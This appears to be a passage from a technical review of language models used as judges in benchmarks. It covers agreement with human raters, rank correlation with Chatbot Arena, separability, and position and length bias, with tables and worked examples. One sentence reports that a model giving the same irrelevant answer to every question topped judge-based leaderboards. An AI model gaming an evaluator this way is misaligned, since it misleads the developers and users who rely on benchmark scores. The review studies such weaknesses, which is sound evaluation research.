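| Quality of replies in a conversation about given facts | Rank correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |

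GPT-4o did about as well as a person on summaries but fell far short on conversation. It exceeded the estimated limit on recipes, which can happen when a judge is consistent and individual people are noisy. Its average kappa across all datasets with fixed labels was 0.28, the same as that of Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download. No model was best at everything, and Bavaresco and colleagues question the common practice of using a single model, usually from the GPT family, for every kind of judgment.

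Some of the worst results have causes other than poor judgment. On the safety dataset, models preferred the labels "unsafe" and "unsure" over "safe". On a set of medical questions, where GPT-4o's kappa was 0.01, many models gave advice or refused to answer instead of outputting a label, and the researchers replaced each missing label with a random one. Better prompts might fix such problems, but none of the changes the researchers tried helped consistently. They tested reworded instructions and worked examples on three of the hardest datasets, and step-by-step reasoning on nearly all of them.

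Agreement can vary just as much within a single task. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 for Kimi to 0.75 for Gemini. A majority vote of the three judges reached 0.74 overall, but its kappa varied from 0.34 on the criterion "Embellishes" to 0.97 on "No Referral".

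On the datasets with scores on a scale, every model that Bavaresco and colleagues tested agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, while experts apply stricter standards, but they call this speculative. The comparison is also confounded because the two groups mostly rated different things. For example, experts scored translations and chains of reasoning, while non-experts scored news summaries and everyday dialogue. In one safety dataset where both groups rated the same conversations, GPT-4o's agreement was similarly poor with both, with a kappa of −0.20 for the experts and −0.22 for the crowd workers.

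*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (November 2026) compares how experts and language models judge the same replies to hateful posts. When the open model OLMo 2 32B compared replies, its average kappa was 0.11 with the experts and 0.39 with 11 other language models. On coherence, its kappa reached 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B in one set-up, but only 0.21 with the experts. Several model judges can therefore agree with each other while all of them miss what the experts are looking for.

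## Agreement on the ranking of models

Developers usually run a benchmark to find out which model is better overall. A judge that agrees with people less often than another judge on single comparisons can still rank the models more accurately. In *AlpacaEval*'s tests, ChatGPT agreed with the human majority less often than the rule of always picking the longer answer did. But across nine models, ChatGPT's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ranking, compared with only 0.27 for the length rule's. *AlpacaEval* warns that nine models are too few for a reliable correlation.

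### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose people prefer model X's answer to model Y's on 60% of questions. A noisy judge that reverses their preference on a random 30% of questions agrees with them 70% of the time. It picks X on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of questions, so it still ranks X above Y. A biased judge agrees with people 80% of the time, but all its errors favour Y. It picks X on 60% − 20% = 40% of questions, so it ranks Y above X despite agreeing with people more often than the noisy judge does.

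With 25 questions, the noisy judge has about a 66% chance of ranking X first. With the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, the chance rises to 99%. The biased judge has a 15% chance of ranking X first with 25 questions and practically none with 805. Adding questions averages out random errors but makes the biased judge's wrong ranking more certain. Random errors still shrink X's lead from 20 points to 8, so the noisy judge needs more questions to detect it.

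The length rule is an extreme case of a biased judge, because it always favours the model that writes more. ChatGPT's verdicts varied widely from run to run, but much of this variation averages out over many questions.

### Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena

To measure how similar two rankings are, most of these studies use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. If people rank five models A, B, C, D, E and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D, E, then d is 1 for B and C and 0 for the others. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

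Some studies instead report Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. In the example, nine of the ten pairs are in the same order, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Tau is usually lower than the Spearman correlation for the same rankings, so the two cannot be compared directly across studies.

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2 with Chatbot Arena on the 38 models that appeared in both. The Spearman correlation was 0.94 with plain win rates and 0.98 after a statistical correction for answer length. The increase was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). The corrected figure was the highest correlation with the Arena that they knew of for any automatic benchmark.

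The corrected AlpacaEval did less well in a test by LMSYS, which developed Arena-Hard. The test used the top 20 models in Chatbot Arena in April 2024 that also had AlpacaEval results. The correlation with the Arena was 0.91 for both the corrected AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and 0.94 for Arena-Hard.

One likely reason for the drop from 0.98 to 0.91 is the narrower range of models. AlpacaEval's leaderboard ran from small early chatbots with win rates of about 2% to GPT-4 Turbo, and almost any judge can tell those apart. If a judge ranks 40 models and puts each one two places too high or too low, the correlation is still 0.985. With errors of the same size, the correlation falls to 0.94 among the top 20 models and 0.62 among the top eight. LMSYS also used only the Arena's English conversations, so the range may not explain the whole difference.

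A high correlation across models of widely varying quality is weak evidence that the judge can rank a few strong, similar models, which is the choice most developers face. The correlation was also measured only on models that were not designed to exploit the judge. In 2024, a model that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question reached top scores on leaderboards that use this kind of judge.

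### Separability and agreement within confidence intervals

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. A model that scores 8.95 ranks above one that scores 8.94, even if another run could easily reverse them. LMSYS therefore introduced two stricter measures based on confidence intervals. To calculate the intervals, a script draws a random sample from the existing judgments, with repeats allowed, and recalculates each model's score. It does this 100 times, and the range that contains the middle 95% of a model's scores is its confidence interval.

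Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Agreement within confidence intervals compares a benchmark with the Arena on the pairs that the Arena separates. The benchmark gets 1 point for a pair if it separates the two models in the same order, −1 if it separates them in the opposite order, and 0 if it does not separate them. The agreement is the average score over these pairs. If a benchmark puts 90 of 100 pairs in the same order as the Arena, puts 5 in the opposite order and does not separate the other 5, its agreement is 85%.

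| 20 top models, April 2024 | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the Arena | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | – |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| Agreement within confidence intervals | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% | – |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval have the same rank correlation, but MT-Bench separates only 22.6% of the model pairs. LMSYS's announcement gives MT-Bench's agreement as 22.6% in the text but 26.1% in the table. The table is almost certainly right, because 22.6% is the share of pairs that MT-Bench separates. Li and colleagues repeat the error in the June 2024 version of their paper.

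Twenty models form 190 pairs, of which MT-Bench separated 43 and the Arena 163. If MT-Bench put all 43 in the same order as the Arena, its agreement would be 43 / 163, or about 26%, which fits the table. MT-Bench therefore seems to have ordered almost all the pairs it separated the same way as the Arena. Its agreement was low because it did not separate most pairs.

LMSYS also measured how well each benchmark predicted the Arena's results. For every pair of models, it converted the benchmark's scores and their uncertainty into a probability that one model was better, then took the squared difference between that probability and the Arena's result (1 or 0). The average, or Brier score, is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for a benchmark that always gives 50%. Arena-Hard scored 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. MT-Bench did better than AlpacaEval on this measure because the Brier score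 penalizes a hesitant forecast less than a confident wrong one. A random sample of 20,000 human votes from the Arena scored 0.08, about the same as Arena-Hard.

This comparison favours Arena-Hard because the same team runs the Arena, which serves as the standard, and took Arena-Hard's questions from Arena users. Small differences in the correlations mean little. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench were level before the October 2024 revision, in which Li and colleagues report 0.93 for Arena-Hard, 0.92 for AlpacaEval and 0.90 for MT-Bench.

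The revised paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for Arena-Hard, 98.6%. For that result, the researchers adjusted both the human votes and GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts for length and formatting, and compared Arena-Hard's ranking with the Arena's ranking on hard English requests. Without the adjustment to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, agreement with the same Arena ranking was 94.4%.

### Why MT-Bench scores bunched together

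GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, which left little room for better models to score higher. If two strong models both score 9 or 10 on nearly every question, only the few harder questions can show which is better.

The small number of questions makes this worse. If a model's 160 grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for its average extends about 0.23 points either way. Two such models' intervals overlap unless their averages differ by nearly half a point, so models with averages of 8.7 and 9.1 would count as inseparable.

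Li and colleagues argue that some benchmarks fail to separate models partly because their questions are too simple. They sampled 50 requests at each level of their seven-point quality scale and had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won more often on requests with higher quality scores. Two other pairs of models were also easier to separate on those requests.

Easy questions are probably not the whole explanation. As a control, the researchers built two benchmarks from 500 randomly chosen Arena requests each, with the same judge and the same 20 models. These benchmarks still separated about 75% of the pairs, more than three times as many as MT-Bench, probably in part because they had over six times as many questions and compared each answer with a baseline instead of grading it alone. But their rankings had correlations of only 0.65 and 0.73 with the Arena's, against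 0.95 for Arena-Hard under the same conditions, so a benchmark can separate models with confidence and still put many of them in the wrong order.

Agreement with the Arena's ranking depended as much on the judge as on the questions. With Claude 3 Opus in place of GPT-4 Turbo, Arena-Hard's correlation with the Arena fell from 0.94 to 0.77, and with Llama 3 70B it fell to 0.71. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.95, and combining its verdicts with GPT-4 Turbo's gave 0.97. Dubois and colleagues found more stable results on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked five models in the same order. Those five ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, so they were easier to rank than close competitors.

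### Automatic leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

The second version of Arena-Hard has 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and 250 creative writing tasks. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how well this version's rankings match the Arena's. They had five open-weight judges compare every pair of 22 models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on all 750 prompts.

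The Kendall correlation with the Arena ranged from 0.33 with Qwen3 8B as the judge to 0.51 with GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's larger open model. At 0.51, the judge and the Arena put about three quarters of the model pairs in the same order. In the October 2024 comparison, the original Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.80, or about nine pairs in ten. The models, questions and judges all changed in between, so the drop does not show that judges became worse, only that the high correlations of 2024 do not automatically carry over to newer models.

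The study also found that the choice of baseline affects the ranking about as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, the correlation with the Arena was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best baseline than with the worst. Very strong models make poor baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat all 21 other models on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions give little information about the order of the other models. Very weak models are also poor baselines, because almost every model beats them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline from the middle of the group.

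Even with a good baseline, the benchmark's 750 questions are too few to separate closely matched models reliably. A question helps to separate two models only if the judge gives them different results against the baseline. If the better model comes out ahead on 55% of such questions, the researchers calculate that a reliable test needs 617 of them. That takes about 1,000 questions in total with o3-mini, the most informative baseline, and almost 1,400 with o3. If the better model comes out ahead on 60% of the useful questions, between 250 and 350 questions in total are enough.

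Other projects use different kinds of judges. On 30 July 2026, Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model to score new models automatically while human votes accumulate. Arena can therefore rank new models in hours instead of days, for text, images and code. *Decentralized Arena*, by Yin, Zhou and colleagues, proposes an automatic ranking that avoids depending on one or a few judges, whose biases could distort it.

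Han and Kim (2026) tested recent judges directly in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They had five models judge 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers from nine 2025 models, showing each pair in both orders, and compared the verdicts with visitors' votes on the same answers. Earlier comparisons were weaker because the judge and the voters saw different questions. The last column of the table shows how often a judge failed to settle on the voters' favourite, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair of models. It covers the 23 pairs of models in which the voters' favourite won at least 60% of the votes.

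| Judge | Kappa on single comparisons | Spearman correlation | Kendall's tau | Pairs of models not settled, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 16 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 3 |

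All the kappas are low, partly because the researchers kept only human votes with a winner, so every tie by a judge counts as a disagreement. Yet Haiku and Flash-Lite ranked the models almost exactly as the voters did, because their errors mostly cancelled out. They needed only 25 verdicts to identify the voters' favourite reliably in 22 of the 23 pairs, while it took 50 or more human votes to do so in eight pairs.

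Luna's ranking did not match the voters'. Luna rated Anthropic's models about 25 points higher than the voters did, and the voters had ranked those three models last. More verdicts with the same bias cannot correct the ranking. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning switched off, which may explain some of its poor result. The comparison also covers only nine models, so the gap between a tau of 0.89 and one of 0.67 amounts to four pairs of models in a different order.

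The two larger Claude models matched the voters less well than the small, cheap Haiku. The larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual visitors do, but the study did not test this. The votes record what people preferred, so a judge that disagrees with them may still be right about which answer is better. Han and Kim suggest that developers who want to predict human votes collect a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task, because collecting more verdicts from an unsuitable judge does not help.

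## Position bias

Position bias is the tendency of a judge comparing two answers to favour one because of its place in the prompt. Researchers can measure it without human labels by running each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and counting how often the verdict changes.

### Bias and random inconsistency

Language models also change their verdicts by chance, even when the prompt stays the same. Repeating a prompt reveals this random inconsistency but not position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every repeat, but picks the other answer after a swap. Over both orders, every model wins exactly half of its comparisons regardless of what it wrote, so the judge is useless for comparing them.

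Wang and colleagues introduced the conflict rate to measure how much the order matters:

conflict rate = pairs whose verdict changes after the swap / all pairs

The verdict here is the answer the judge prefers, not its position. A judge that picks the first answer in both orders has preferred two different answers, which counts as a conflict. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore has a conflict rate of 100%, while one that picks at random and never declares a tie has a rate of about 50%.

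A conflict rate alone does not separate position bias from chance. The direction of the changes helps, because random changes favour the first and second positions about equally, while position bias favours one of them. Repeating the same prompt also helps, because it shows how often the verdict changes without a swap. In the 2026 audit by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest score of the judges tested for repeatability (0.992, where 1 is perfect), yet it changed 19% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers were swapped.

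### The Vicuna questions in both orders

Wang and colleagues used the 80 questions and the prompt from the March 2023 Vicuna test and ran every comparison with the answers in both orders. GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged Vicuna-13B's answers against those of ChatGPT and the weaker Alpaca-13B.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
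| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% (37 of 80) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% (4 of 80) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% (66 of 80) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% (42 of 80) |

With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 41 questions when its answer came first and on 19 when it came second. Someone could have made Vicuna look equal to ChatGPT by always putting Vicuna's answer first.

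*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that GPT-4 judged each pair only once in each order, so some of the 37 changed verdicts may be random. But chance is unlikely to explain most of them. Random changes would have helped Vicuna about as often as they hurt it, and Vicuna won 22 fewer comparisons when its answer came second.

Vicuna won 74 of its 80 comparisons with Alpaca in each answer order, but four verdicts changed when the order was switched. These changes cancelled out in the win rate, so equal win rates do not show that order had no effect on individual questions.

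This paper's often-quoted result that Vicuna could beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions comes from using ChatGPT, not GPT-4, as the judge. ChatGPT strongly favoured the second answer, so Vicuna won 66 comparisons when its answer came second and only 2 when it came first. By coincidence, ChatGPT's verdict also changed on 66 of the 80 pairs when the answers were swapped. GPT-4 favoured the first answer, but much less strongly.

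### MT-Bench's test with near-identical answers

Zheng and colleagues designed a harder test, in which the two answers were about equally good. GPT-3.5 answered each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, using a setting that makes its output vary, and three judges compared the two answers in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent after the swap | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable reply |
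|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0% | 1.2% |

GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three, but when its verdict depended on the order, it favoured the first answer six times as often as the second. Its verdict depended on the order more often in this test than it would in normal use, since even people sometimes could not tell the two answers apart. A careful judge would have declared a tie on many of these pairs, and a tie in both orders counts as consistent.

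The judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, but small differences in wording were enough to reveal position bias. A test on identical answers can therefore miss the bias completely.

The researchers also renamed the assistants to check whether the judges were reacting to the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" rather than to the order of the answers. Renaming barely affected GPT-4, which was consistent in 66.2% of cases. Much of Claude-v1's apparent position bias, however, had been a preference for the name "Assistant A". After the change, its consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first.

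### Why close pairs suffer most

A simple model explains why GPT-4 changed so many verdicts on Vicuna and ChatGPT and so few on Vicuna and Alpaca. Suppose GPT-4 gives one extra point to whichever answer comes first. If answer X deserves an 8 and answer Y a 7.5, X wins 9 to 7.5 when it comes first and loses 8.5 to 8 when it comes second. If Y deserves only a 5, X wins 9 to 5 in one order and 8 to 6 in the other. The order changes the winner only when the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus for coming first.

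The evidence fits this model. Wang and colleagues grouped the Vicuna pairs by the difference between GPT-4's two scores. The order of the answers strongly affected verdicts on pairs at most one point apart, but verdicts on pairs at least three points apart were fairly stable. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of the pairs with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B, the weakest of the three.

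Consistency also varied with the type of question. When the answers were swapped, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same on 86% of mathematics and coding pairs, but on only 44% in science, 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. Order therefore mattered most on open-ended questions, where developers most need a judge. Even the consistent verdicts on mathematics were often wrong, because GPT-4 accepted incorrect solutions and could make the same mistake in both orders.

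Developers who compare two versions of one chatbot should therefore expect a conflict rate closer to the 46% for Vicuna and ChatGPT than to the 5% for Vicuna and Alpaca.

### Why an instruction to ignore the order did not help

The original Vicuna prompt instructed GPT-4 not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment, but GPT-4 still changed 37 of 80 verdicts. The MT-Bench prompt contained a similar warning. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, along with the request for a written explanation, GPT-4's consistency on the near-identical answers fell from 65.0% to 62.5%, a difference of two questions out of 80.

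A likely reason is that the judge cannot detect its own bias. Each prompt presents the answers in only one order, so the judge cannot compare its verdict with the one it would give if they were swapped. It can also produce plausible reasons for either verdict, as GPT-4 did with the two answers about business etiquette in Japan.

Changing the form of the verdict affected consistency more than the warning did, but not always for the better. When the judges had to give two scores instead of choosing between the answers, GPT-4's consistency fell to 51.2%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 46.2% to 55.0%. The same prompt may make one judge more consistent and another less, which is a reason to test the exact combination of judge and prompt.

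### Random order, ties and averages

The cheapest remedy is to randomise the order of each pair, as AlpacaEval does, because this needs no extra calls to the judge. Individual verdicts remain biased, but the bias no longer systematically favours one model. With random ordering, Vicuna's win rate against ChatGPT in Wang and colleagues' comparison would average about 37.5%, halfway between its win rates when its answer was shown first and when it was shown second.

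Randomizing the order adds noise, however, so it works best with many questions. At least 22 of the 80 results depended on whether Vicuna's answer came first. If a coin flip set the order for each of those, a single run would typically land about three percentage points above or below the average. Ten times as many questions would reduce that to about one point.

A second option, used in Zheng and colleagues' agreement study, is to judge every pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This doubles the cost and prevents position alone from deciding a comparison, but it can discard a lot of information. Applied to Vicuna and ChatGPT, it would turn 37 of 80 verdicts into ties, some because the answers were equally good and others only because the judge was unstable. If a benchmark then leaves out ties, an unstable judge looks better than it is, as happened with Claude-v1 on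 MT-Bench.

Averaging keeps more information than the stricter rule, which declares a tie whenever the winner changes with the order. The judge scores both answers in both orders, and a script averages each answer's two scores. Suppose X gets 9 and Y gets 7 when X comes first, and X gets 7 and Y gets 8 when Y comes first. The stricter rule gives a tie, but the averages are 8 for X and 7.5 for Y, so X wins narrowly. If appearing first adds the same bonus to any answer, each answer receives it once and the bonus cancels out. It doesn't cancel out completely if its size depends on the answer or if a score is already at the top of the scale.

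OpenAI used this approach in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether ChatGPT's replies reflected stereotypes linked to a user's name. A language model compared replies to the same request from users with different names and judged whether the difference represented a harmful stereotype. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. As in AlpacaEval 2, they used the probabilities of the possible verdicts instead of a single verdict.

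### Better prompts and trained judges

Asking for the explanation before the score can make a weak judge much more stable. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's conflict rate on the Vicuna–ChatGPT pairs fell from 82.5% to 35.0% when they put the explanation first and combined three sampled responses. With a prompt that asked directly for the better answer, the same change lowered the rate only from 50.0% to 42.5%. GPT-4 probably gains less, since the standard MT-Bench prompt already puts the explanation first and GPT-4 still changed its verdict on about a third of the near-identical answers.

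Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three example judgments to the prompt: one in which the first answer was better, one in which the second was better, and one tie. GPT-4 then favoured the first answer in 10.0% of cases, down from 30.0%, but favoured the second in 12.5%, up from 5.0%. GPT-3.5 also became more consistent, but its bias moved from the first answer to the second.

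The longer prompts made each judgment four times as expensive, which is twice the cost of running the original prompt in both orders. They also did not bring GPT-4's verdicts closer to the human raters' verdicts on MT-Bench. The researchers therefore kept the prompt without examples and relied on swapping the order of the answers.

Training can make a poor judge more consistent. Without extra training, Vicuna-13B was consistent on at most 16.2% of the near-identical pairs and often ignored the required format. After training on 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, it reached 65.0%, the same as GPT-4 with the standard prompt, but about a third of its verdicts still depended on the order of the answers.

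### Humans for the least stable fifth

A judge's instability can also show where human help is most useful. Wang and colleagues collected six GPT-4 verdicts on each pair, three in each order, and measured how much they varied. Their measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the six verdicts that have a given outcome for one of the models, and the sum runs over the three possible outcomes (win, tie or loss). Six identical verdicts give an entropy of 0. Three wins and three losses give 0.69, and two of each outcome give 1.10, the maximum. The researchers sent the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy (16 of 80) to human annotators and kept GPT-4's averaged verdict on the rest.

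The table shows how often each method matched the majority label of the three annotators, with ties included. For methods that used only one order, that order was random.

| Method | Match with the human majority | Cohen's kappa | Cost for 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, score first | 52.7% | 0.24 | $2.00 |
| GPT-4, explanation first | 56.5% | 0.29 | $2.00 |
| GPT-4, six explanations in one order | 60.9% | 0.33 | $6.38 |
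| GPT-4, three explanations in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | $6.38 |
| The same, with humans judging 16 pairs | 73.8% | 0.56 | $23.10 |
| One human annotator, on average | 71.7% | 0.54 | $30.00 |

The fairest test of swapping compares the third and fourth rows, because both methods use six verdicts and cost the same. The difference is 1.6 points, or about one question out of 80. Most of the improvement from 52.7% to 62.5% came from asking for explanations first and averaging several verdicts. Swapping is still worthwhile because it stops the order from favouring one model, but this small test gives little evidence that it makes individual verdicts more accurate.

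The largest gain came from the human labels, but the researchers calculated it generously. The labels for the 16 unstable pairs appear to come from the same majority vote that serves as the correct answer, so all 16 would be right by definition. In that case, GPT-4 matched the majority on 43 of the other 64 pairs, or 67%. Since it had matched the majority on 50 of all 80 pairs before the human labels were added, it must have been right on only 7 of the 16 unstable pairs, or 44%. Instability was thus a useful warning of error, but the combined method's 73.8% does not show that it judges better than a person.

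The figure for a single annotator is also inflated, because each person's vote counted towards the majority. The three annotators matched the majority on 68.8%, 70.0% and 76.3% of the pairs, so people found these comparisons hard too.

Human labels account for $18 of the $23.10. That covers three people judging 16 pairs, assuming three minutes per pair and a wage of about $7.50 an hour, near the US minimum. At the same rate, having three people judge all 80 pairs would cost $90. At the $35 an hour that the MT-Bench raters earned, the 16 pairs alone would cost $84.

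### Fifteen judges compared

Wang and Zheng's teams tested only a few judges from early 2023. Shi, Ma and colleagues ran a broader study, *Judging the Judges* (2024), which they later extended to 15 judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On MT-Bench questions, the judges compared answers from 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B and had to pick a winner. On DevBench, a software development benchmark, they compared the work of ten models with a human baseline and could declare a tie.

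The study measures repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness separately. Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs of the same prompt that give the most common verdict. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places, or one minus the conflict rate. Preference fairness measures which position the changed verdicts favour. It is −1 if every verdict changes and always favours the answer shown first, +1 if every verdict changes and always favours the answer shown second, and 0 if the changed verdicts favour neither position overall.

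For example, suppose 20 of 100 verdicts change, 15 in favour of the first answer and 5 in favour of the second. The study weights each count by its share of the changed verdicts, which gives 5 × 0.25 − 15 × 0.75 = −10. Rescaled to between −1 and +1, the preference fairness is −0.10. A judge that changes few verdicts therefore gets a score near zero even if most of those changes go the same way.

| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Lean, MT-Bench | Lean, DevBench |
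|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.83 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.79 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.76 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.76 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.23 | +0.18 | +0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

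GPT-4o gave practically the same verdict every time it saw the same prompt, yet it changed 24% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Random variation cannot explain these changes. For GPT-4, a stability of 0.97 over three runs means two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 6% of the time, while swapping the answers changed 18% of the verdicts. However, even pure guessing between two possible verdicts would give a stability of 0.75 over three runs and a position consistency of 0.50.

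GPT-4's consistency of 0.82 is higher than the 0.65 in Zheng and colleagues' test, probably because most of the 30 models' answers differed more in quality from Vicuna's than two answers from the same model do. The direction of the bias also varied. GPT-4 showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but favoured the first answer on DevBench, where GPT-4 Turbo favoured the second. Correcting for the bias by taking points away from the first answer could therefore make it worse on another task.

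Shi and colleagues found that the length of the question and answers had little to do with position bias, while verdicts were more consistent when the answers differed more in quality. Their method partly builds in the link with quality. They measured the difference in quality by a model's win rate with the same judge, and counted a verdict that changed when the answers swapped places as half a win, so a win rate of 90% requires at least 80% of the verdicts to be consistent. Zheng and colleagues' comparison of three pairs of models is better evidence on this point, because human raters independently confirmed that LLaMA-13B was much weaker than GPT-3.5.

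Adding a third answer makes verdicts less consistent. In a smaller test that put each of three answers in each position once, GPT-4o picked the same winner in all three orders 68% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 34%. Some decline is inevitable because three verdicts have to match instead of two, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell far more than GPT-4o's.

### Where judges stand in 2026

Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two Gemini 2.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B on 50 pairs of identical answers and concluded that position bias had become negligible. The rates at which each judge chose the first and the second answer differed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But even the judges of 2023 always declared a tie when the answers were identical. The result shows that the models recognise copies, but not how they behave when two different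 answers are about equally good.

Other tests still show position bias. Norman and colleagues presented each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.045 for GPT-4o and 0.083 for the newer GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. But the best judges have improved a great deal. Swapping the answers changed fewer than 4% of the MT-Bench verdicts of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

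Judging each pair of answers in both orders can still improve agreement with human raters. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, including ties, Soumik found that swapping the order and declaring a tie when the two verdicts conflicted raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 points, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Combining the swap with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, and both gains remained significant after the correction. GPT-4o's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

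Researchers continue to check for position bias in new kinds of judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026), a study of whether decision models can replace language models as judges, compares one decision model, Jev, with 16 other judges on accuracy and on the stability of their verdicts under reordering.

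## Length and formatting bias

A longer answer often wins because it has more content. A judge has a length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, only if it favours longer answers beyond what their content merits. Research on this bias mixes three claims that need different evidence. Researchers can show that a judge prefers longer answers by counting how often the longer of two answers wins. To show that its preference is stronger than people's, they also need human votes on the same pairs. To show that it rewards length that adds nothing, they have to lengthen an answer without adding content and see whether the verdict changes.

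### Longer answers and human votes

*AlpacaEval* reports that, on pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 characters, crowd workers chose the longer answer 64% of the time and its GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. A rater with no length preference would choose the longer answer 50% of the time, so the crowd workers shared 14 points of the judge's 18-point preference for longer answers.

GPT-4's preference for longer answers depends on the prompt. It chose the longer answer 74% of the time with LMSYS's prompt but only 60% with AlpacaFarm's, which is less often than the crowd workers did. Llama 3 70B chose it 79% of the time. The developers advise against judges that exceed 70%. They also suspect that the crowd workers' preference for longer answers came from how the labels were collected and is not a true human preference. If so, a judge that matches the crowd workers may still have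 a length bias.

Fadnis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *INSPECTORRAGET*, found a similar pattern on MT-Bench. Answer length correlated strongly with win rate, whether GPT-4 or human experts did the judging. But the models that usually gave the longer answer (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1) were also the better ones, so a judge that scored only quality would have produced the same correlation.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write every answer so that they could separate length from model quality. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions from the Vicuna test, half of them about 100 words long and half about 50. Some versions were correct, while others contained factual errors or the language mistakes of an English learner. Wu and Aji edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

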